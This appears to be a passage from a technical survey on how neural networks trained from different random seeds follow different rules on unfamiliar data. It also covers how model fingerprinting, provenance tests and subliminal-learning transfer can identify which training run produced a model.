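A simple theory suggests when the straight line should hold. Miller and colleagues consider two classes of points that form round clouds in a space with d dimensions. The shift brings the clouds' centres closer together or further apart by a factor α, moves them in a random direction and multiplies the clouds' width by γ. If a classifier with a flat boundary has converted accuracy z on familiar data, its converted accuracy on shifted data is close to

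(α/γ) · z.

With α/γ = 0.7, a classifier with 97.7% accuracy on familiar data (z = 2) falls to about 92% on unfamiliar data (z = 1.4). The random direction hardly matters when d is large, because it is nearly perpendicular to whatever direction the classifier uses. The possible deviation from the line shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

The argument fails if someone chooses the direction of the shift with a particular model in mind. D'Amour and colleagues analysed pairs of very wide networks that had random first layers and equal error on familiar data. A small shift chosen to hurt one network could roughly triple its error and leave the other's almost unchanged. HANS is a milder case, since its designers chose sentences on which the shortcuts they expected models to learn would fail.

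The linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data can also break down when the shift changes the shape of the data's distribution. Ordinary random noise varies equally in all directions, unlike real images. When Miller and colleagues added such noise to CIFAR-10 images, accuracy on the original images explained only 44% of the variance in accuracy on the noisy ones. When the noise had the same pattern of variation as the images, accuracy on the originals explained 93%.

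The two bodies of evidence largely concern different kinds of shift. Accuracy on familiar data is a good predictor of accuracy on new data when the new data are a fresh sample of similar material, or when a change such as fog makes the task harder for all models in a similar way. It is a poor predictor when rules that fit the training data equally well give different answers on the new inputs. A change of camera or hospital can be either kind of shift, and only testing can show which.

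### Seeds that split into two groups

More recent work shows that networks trained from different seeds sometimes fall into distinct groups rather than varying continuously. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small Transformers to classify strings of brackets. In the training data, a string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, all properly nested, or failed both conditions. A network could therefore classify these strings correctly by counting brackets or by checking the nesting. The two rules give different answers for the string ")(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but isn't properly nested.

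All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On strings where the counting and nesting rules give different answers, most networks fell into a counting cluster or a nesting cluster. Networks in a small third cluster classified these strings by the first bracket alone, although they did not do so on familiar strings. Networks with one layer never learned nesting, while those with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending partly on the random seed.

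The networks' attention patterns on familiar strings helped predict which rule they would follow on unfamiliar ones. However, when the experimenters tested the effect of the attention heads that predicted nesting, some of them worked against it. So a feature can be a reliable sign of a rule without being part of the mechanism that carries it out.

Language models trained on artificial English show a similar split. In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis trained models to turn statements into questions. Moving the first auxiliary to the front works for "The cat can chase the dogs that can swim", but it turns "The cat that can't swim can climb" into the nonsensical "Can't the cat that swim can climb?" The correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary, so the model must track the sentence's hierarchical structure.

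The training questions were consistent with both rules, and the networks from all 50 seeds scored 100% on familiar questions. On sentences where the rules gave different answers, every run that had stabilised scored either 0% or 100%. In other runs, the score on these sentences swung back and forth throughout training, even though accuracy on familiar questions was steady. A network's score on unfamiliar data may therefore depend on when training stopped.

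### Abilities that only some seeds acquire

Training runs can also split into those that learn a skill and those that don't. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained 200 small Transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Networks with one layer always failed. Above a minimum size, networks of the same size did well or badly depending on the random seed, and the share that succeeded rose gradually as the networks grew.

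Someone who trained only one network of each size could see a sudden jump in ability even if the odds of a network having that ability changed gradually with size. Scoring answers as right or wrong can also create an artificial jump. Zhao and colleagues checked for this by measuring loss, which varies smoothly, and the networks still fell into two groups.

They found a similar split in Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random weights 80 times and trained each resulting model further on data that included 10% multiple-choice questions from the MMLU test. One group of the 0.5-billion-weight models scored near 0% because its models did not answer in the required format. The other group scored at least about 25%, the level of guessing, as did all the 1.5-billion-weight models. The split therefore mostly reflected whether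 a model had learned the format. Models of the same size also shared nearly all their pretrained weights.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained entirely separately, using the ten PolyPythias seeds at each of five sizes. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some seeds of the smaller models never learned it, while all ten learned it at 160 million and 410 million weights. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied between seeds.

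The skill appeared abruptly, when several attention heads learned the necessary patterns, such as attending to the previous token. The experimenters recovered most of the improvement by copying the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first saved model that could do a task into the last one that couldn't. The main results use a single prompt per task, so they concern narrow skills, although the experimenters report that the findings also hold with several prompts.

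### Whether scale or broader data narrows the spread

Greater scale helps when models might otherwise not learn a skill at all, as in the number-sequence and multiple-choice tasks. It doesn't reliably help when two rules both fit the training data. In the question task, Zhao and colleagues found that three-layer models clustered around 70% on unfamiliar sentences, having fully learned neither rule. Six-layer models scored higher on average but varied more, with most reaching 100% and some falling to 0%.

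The image classifiers show no clear trend either. BiT had a smaller spread than ResNet-50 on pixelated images and a larger one on images with changed contrast and on ObjectNet. The comparison is imperfect because BiT was more accurate, had more training data and started from shared weights. Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger language models trained from different seeds do become more similar on familiar text. No comparable set of seeds exists for the largest commercial models, so it is unknown whether the splits persist in them.

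Broader training data can reduce differences between seeds if it adds the right kind of variety, although a moderate increase in variety can first make them larger. Qin and colleagues varied the number of distinct sentence structures in an additional task where models repeated statements. With fewer than five structures, training was stable, but the models memorised the structures instead of learning a general rule. With 5 to 20, results were unstable and differed between seeds. With 50 or more, the models reliably learned the hierarchical rule.

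The content of the training data matters as well as its variety. None of the 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule unless the repeated statements included clauses in the middle of a sentence, such as "that can't swim" in the example above. In the tumour experiments, strongly altering the training images reduced the variation on images from the new hospital but did not eliminate it, and pretraining on ImageNet did not make accuracy on familiar data a better guide to accuracy on the new images. When several rules fit the training data equally well, adding data irrelevant to those rules may not favour any of them.

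### How to test for a split

1. **List the plausible rules.** Write down the different rules that would fit the training data, including shortcuts such as background colour or word overlap.
2. **Choose inputs on which the rules differ.** Also include similar inputs on which they agree, as HANS does, to check that a model can handle the new format at all.
3. **Train several seeds.** Repeat the pretraining too if the conclusion is meant to cover it. If a share p of runs behaves in some unusual way, R runs will all miss it with probability (1 − p)^R. For behaviour found in one run in five, that is 33% with five seeds and 11% with ten.
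4. **Compare the spread with noise.** Confirm that the runs have similar familiar accuracy, then check whether their scores on the new inputs vary more than independent errors would allow.
5. **Report every run.** Plot the individual scores and give the share of runs that follow each rule. If half the runs score 0% and half score 100%, the mean of 50% describes none of them.

Medians can also hide differences between training runs. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned vision transformers to judge whether two squiggles were identical, then tested them on other kinds of object. The median accuracies over five seeds averaged 97.8%, but one seed did much worse.

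Even a careful test across random seeds can miss rare behaviour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 networks to find a white line, and only one of them navigated well while strongly preferring a white gem to a yellow line. It takes about 1,500 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-512 outcome at least once. When that many runs are impractical, an alternative from Teney and colleagues is to train a few models together with a penalty that pushes them to rely on different features. This can reveal rules that fit the data, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce them.

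If the runs follow different rules, a developer can add training examples on which those rules give different answers, or keep a run that follows the intended rule. A run chosen this way needs a second set of unfamiliar inputs for its final test, because the developer selected it partly for its score on the first set.

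## Identifying a training run from a model's behaviour

Networks that differ only in their random seed can follow different rules on unfamiliar inputs, and some differences between runs are consistent enough to identify which run produced a model. These differences could help a customer check which model a company is actually serving, or help a developer show that a rival's product is a copy.

### What a fingerprint must do

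A behavioural fingerprint used to identify a training run must change little when someone measures the model again or trains it further, but it must differ between runs that use the same recipe. Its users must also know how often it matches a model to the wrong run.

Language models generate text partly at random, so repeated measurements of the same model differ. *DISTDNA* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this noise by collecting several answers to each prompt. With R answers per prompt, the expected squared error in the fingerprint is proportional to 1/R, so collecting four answers instead of one halves the typical error.

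Extra answers don't help if the sampling settings have changed. In a test on 41 models, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 moved a model's fingerprint by an average of 0.975 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than the 0.943 difference between two models from the same family. Hu and colleagues therefore record each known model at several settings. With four answers to each of 20 prompts, they picked the right one of 115 models 81% of the time by choosing the closest record, and 90% of the time with a trained classifier. The method always picks one of the 115, so it gives a wrong answer whenever the true model isn't on the list.

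Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, measured the rate of false matches for a simpler check. The check repeatedly prompts a model, in four languages, for one-word answers such as a random number between 1 and 100. Models strongly favour certain answers, and these differ from model to model. The check accepts a model's claimed identity if the distribution of its answers is close enough to that of a trusted copy. Across 165 models, with the cut-off set to make the two error rates equal, it rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors.

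Even with that error rate, most of the services the check flags can be honest ones. If 50 out of 1,000 services secretly used the wrong model, the check would catch about 46 of them, but it would also flag about 69 of the 950 honest services, so 60% of its flags would be false. The wrong models in this test were other published models. Two models trained with the same recipe but different random seeds would probably be harder to tell apart.

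### Fingerprints in ordinary text

Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, tested whether ordinary text reveals which of several models wrote it. Each model continued the opening 50 characters of up to a million web pages. The researchers then trained two classifiers to identify the source of a text. One used only token counts, and the other was a pretrained Transformer that processed the whole text.

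The seed experiment used three models with one billion weights each, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The models scored similarly on standard tests. The Transformer classifier attributed 46.1% of texts to the right model, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

| What differed between the models | Guessing | Token counts | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker and training data (six models) | 16.7% | 49.2% | 85.0% |
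| Size | 33.3% | 39.0% | 55.6% |
| Learning rate | 33.3% | 39.4% | 49.4% |
| Seed (initial weights and data order) | 33.3% | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| Weight decay | 33.3% | 37.9% | 43.0% |
| Initial weights only | 33.3% | 38.0% | 39.9% |

Changing the seed mainly affected how often the models used each token, since the classifier that processed the whole text did little better than the one that counted tokens. Most of this effect seems to come from data order. The token-count classifier did about as well when only the data order differed as when both the order and the initial weights differed, and it did worse when only the initial weights differed.

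Suzuki and colleagues trained further models on one trillion tokens and tested them at six points during training. Identification accuracy fell as training went on, whether the models differed in data order or in initial weights. This fits the slow late convergence between seeds that Fehlauer and colleagues observed in larger models. The fingerprint may therefore be weakest in the models that matter most, such as Llama 2, which was trained on about two trillion tokens.

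Fine-tuning doesn't remove the differences that identify a pretraining run, and it can add new ones. Three models pretrained from different initial weights could still be distinguished with 40.8% accuracy after fine-tuning on the same examples in the same order. Three copies of a single pretrained model, fine-tuned on the same examples in different orders, could be distinguished with 40.3% accuracy.

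An accuracy of 46.1% is too low to identify the source of one text, but an inspector can collect many texts from a model and let the classifier vote. Suppose its errors split evenly, so that each of the two wrong models gets 26.95% of the votes on average, and that its errors on different texts are independent. Over 100 texts, the right model leads each rival by an average of 19.15 votes. The standard deviation of that lead is

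√(100 × [0.461 + 0.2695 − (0.461 − 0.2695)²]) ≈ 8.3 votes.

The average lead is 2.3 standard deviations, so each rival has about a 1% chance of catching up. The vote is right about 98% of the time, compared with about 64% for ten texts. If the models differed only in their initial weights, the inspector would need nearly four times as many texts for the same reliability.

Pooling can't correct a consistent error. If the classifier attributes 40% of model A's texts to A and 45% to B, pooling more texts makes it more likely to choose B. An average accuracy of 46.1% over three models doesn't rule this out, so an inspector should first check how the classifier's errors are distributed for each model. Texts on similar subjects may also share errors, in which case 100 texts provide less evidence than the calculation assumes.

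Refusals can be a much stronger signal. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that refusal rates on fixed prompts identified the pretraining run in 75 of 75 cases. The average correlation was 0.984 within a run, 0.811 across runs of the same recipe and 0.779 across recipes.

### Tracing a model to its initial weights

Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) found in *Transformers Are Born Biased* that transformers are biased towards certain tokens before any training. They gave untrained models thousands of sequences of random tokens and recorded which next token each model ranked as most likely. The vocabulary had about 50,000 tokens, so an unbiased model would rank each token first for about one in 50,000 sequences. One model with 1.2 billion weights ranked the same token first for 10.2% of the sequences. The same architecture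 with another random seed was biased towards a different token.

Activation functions such as ReLU are part of the cause. ReLU's outputs have no negative entries, so even the output vectors for unrelated inputs point partly in the same direction. In a simplified layer, the average cosine similarity between two unrelated inputs rises from 0 to 1/π, or about 0.32. The random weights that follow turn this common direction into one specific to the seed. Attention strengthens the effect, because averaging over many tokens cancels their differences and keeps what they have in common.

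Training changes these preferences but leaves a faint trace. A method called SeedPrint looks for the trace in two models as follows:

1. Feed both models the same random inputs and record the vectors from the last hidden layer.
2. List the dimensions with the highest average values in each model, and keep those that appear on both lists.
3. For each of these dimensions, compute the rank correlation between the two models' values over the inputs.
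4. Compare these correlations with those obtained from two tables of random numbers. If the models' correlations are significantly higher, conclude that the models share their initial weights.

The last step of SeedPrint uses a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the models are unrelated. SeedPrint declares a match when the p-value is below 0.01.

SeedPrint linked four small trained models to their own initial weights, with p-values of 0.003 or less. When it compared trained models with the initial weights of others trained on the same data in the same order, the p-values were all 0.035 or more, so identical data had not made the fingerprints converge. Among larger models, SeedPrint linked CodeLlama-7B to Llama-2-7B, although CodeLlama had trained on another 500 billion tokens. The p-value was 0.002, which is much weaker evidence than for copies with less further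 training.

There is less evidence about false matches. SeedPrint made none in ten comparisons between unrelated small Llama-style models, but a method that falsely matches 10% of unrelated pairs would also get all ten right about 35% of the time. SeedPrint's p-values also depend on the assumption that tables of random numbers behave like unrelated models.

SeedPrint requires access to a model's internal vectors, so a customer who sees only the model's text output can't use it. Someone trying to disguise a copy could also rotate its residual stream, which would change those vectors without changing the model's answers.

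### Recovering the order of the training data

The order of the training data leaves a trace because language models memorize recent training examples better than early ones. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use this trace to test whether a suspect model descends from a particular training run. They take a random sample of the run's training texts, measure the probability that the suspect model gives each one, and correlate these probabilities with the texts' positions in the run. Dividing by the probabilities from an unrelated model makes the test more sensitive, because it corrects for some texts being easier to predict than others.

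If the developer shuffled the data at random, a model with no connection to the run can't favour the later texts except by chance. This is true even if the model trained on the same texts in another order. The test therefore has a known rate of false matches. With a cut-off of 0.01, it wrongly links 1% of unrelated models to the run.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, the p-value was about 10⁻⁸ or less. They also developed a version of the test that needs only text from the suspect model. They repeat the last part of the original training run several times on reshuffled data, then check whether the text is unusually probable under the original model. A few hundred tokens can be enough, but the retraining requires extra computation.

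Both versions require the run's training texts in the order they were used, which most developers don't publish. They also can't distinguish the original run from a second run that used the same order.

### Testing weights for a common origin

Someone with the weights of two models can use permutation symmetry to test whether the models are related. Fine-tuning leaves each hidden unit in its place, so unit 7 of a fine-tuned copy still resembles unit 7 of the original. If the models are unrelated, unit 7 of one is no more likely to resemble unit 7 of the other than any of the other's remaining units.

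In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) pair up the units of two models by the similarity of their weights or activations, as in weight matching and activation matching, and test whether the pairing follows the units' numbering. For unrelated models, every pairing is equally likely, so the p-values are exact. Even with only ten units, a pairing would follow the numbering perfectly by chance only once in 3.6 million (10!) cases. The full test combines the results from every layer.

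The experimenters applied the test to 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. It identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer's number format to represent. One of the 21 models was a copy of Llama 2 that had been trained on another 750 billion tokens. The test also showed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the company Mistral, was related to Llama 2.

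Zhu and colleagues checked for false matches by training two seven-billion-parameter OLMo models on the same dataset, with different initial weights and data orders. The test showed no sign of a common origin at any of four points in training, up to 18 billion tokens.

Comparing outputs was much less reliable. CodeLlama was derived from Llama 2, but by one measure its next-token probabilities differed more from Llama 2's than did those of Amber, an independently trained model. Similar outputs are therefore poor evidence that one model is a copy of another.

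Shuffling a copy's hidden units defeats the exact test without changing what the copy does, so Zhu and colleagues designed a second test. In many language models, each hidden unit multiplies two signals, and any shuffle has to move both signals together. The test pairs the two models' units once by the first signal and once by the second, then checks whether the two pairings agree. It has no exact guarantee, but on the 141 unrelated pairs its results were distributed roughly as p-values should be, and it detected every related pair.

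Neither test detects distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's outputs. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if their initial weights were independent, even when one was trained on the other's outputs.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can pass on more than the training examples seem to contain, an effect called subliminal learning that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a teacher model is told to love cats and then continues sequences of numbers. The experimenters discard any output that contains anything except numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it may choose cats more often than it did before.

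A student model picks up a teacher's trait mainly when the two share a starting point. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that preferences for cats, dogs and tigers didn't pass between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. If transfer required a shared starting point, it could be used to test whether two models have one.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise the theoretical explanation from Cloud and colleagues, which a simple case can illustrate. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small amount Δ, while the student is still at that point. Let J be the matrix that gives the effect of each weight on each output, for the number sequences. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One step of gradient descent on the squared difference moves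 the student in the direction JᵀJΔ, and

Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²,

which can't be negative. The step therefore never points away from the teacher's weights, whatever the training examples are about, and it may bring the love of cats with it. A student with different weights has a different J, so its step has no such connection to Δ.

Tang and colleagues used Pythia models with 160 million weights to test how much sharing matters. They compared each student with control students whose teachers had no special preference. The last column gives the median increase in the probability of naming the chosen animal, counting only students that exceeded every control.

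| What teacher and student shared | Students that exceeded every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer was far stronger from the same model, but it also occurred when the models shared neither initial weights nor data order, with an increase of 61 points in one such case. Among OLMo models, sharing only the initial weights gave no clear advantage over sharing neither the weights nor the training text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also reports that traits can pass between different models when the training examples cover a broad range of subjects. Treating transfer as proof of a common origin would therefore produce false matches.

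Failed transfer doesn't prove separate origins either. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depended on the size of the adapters used for fine-tuning and on the instructions that came before the question. In one setting, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same instructions as in training and 12.9% when it had none, compared with 8.9% before training. They also report that the effect disappears when all the weights are trainable, although Tang and colleagues observed it in Pythia under those conditions.

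### What an inspector can conclude

An inspector checking whether a model came from a declared run needs something from that run to compare it with. Depending on the test, this could be a saved model, the initial weights or the ordered training data. If the weights of both models are available, the exact test by Zhu and colleagues is a good first choice. If the inspector can only obtain probabilities from the model, the data-order test gives the same kind of guarantee. If neither is possible, the inspector can fall back on classifying the model's text, but this works only if the true source is among the candidates.

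Repeating the declared run may not produce a suitable reference, because even a fixed seed can lead to a different model. When Chang and colleagues repeated a run from its own seed, refusal rates correlated at only 0.844, much closer to the correlation for a new seed than to the correlation within a run. An inspector who relied on such a repeat could wrongly accuse an honest developer. Tests based on initial weights or data order could instead miss an undeclared second run, because a run that reused either could match the declared one.

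A match shows that two models are related, not that the developer declared the run accurately. Initial weights exist before training starts, so tracing them reveals nothing about the data or the amount of computation that followed. The data-order test can confirm that the declared texts affected the model, but the developer could have mixed in others. A fingerprint that survives training on hundreds of billions of further tokens can't show whether training stopped when the developer said it did. To check those claims, the inspector needs training records and a way to repeat selected steps exactly, as the OPEN-1B software allows.

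An inspector who compares one model with 100 unrelated runs, at a false-match rate of 1%, should expect one false match. Lowering the p-value cut-off from 0.01 to 0.0001 keeps the chance of any false match among the 100 to at most 1%. An exact p-value limits only how often a test links unrelated models, so a model that does not match may still have come from the declared run, especially if somebody has since shuffled its units or trained it extensively.
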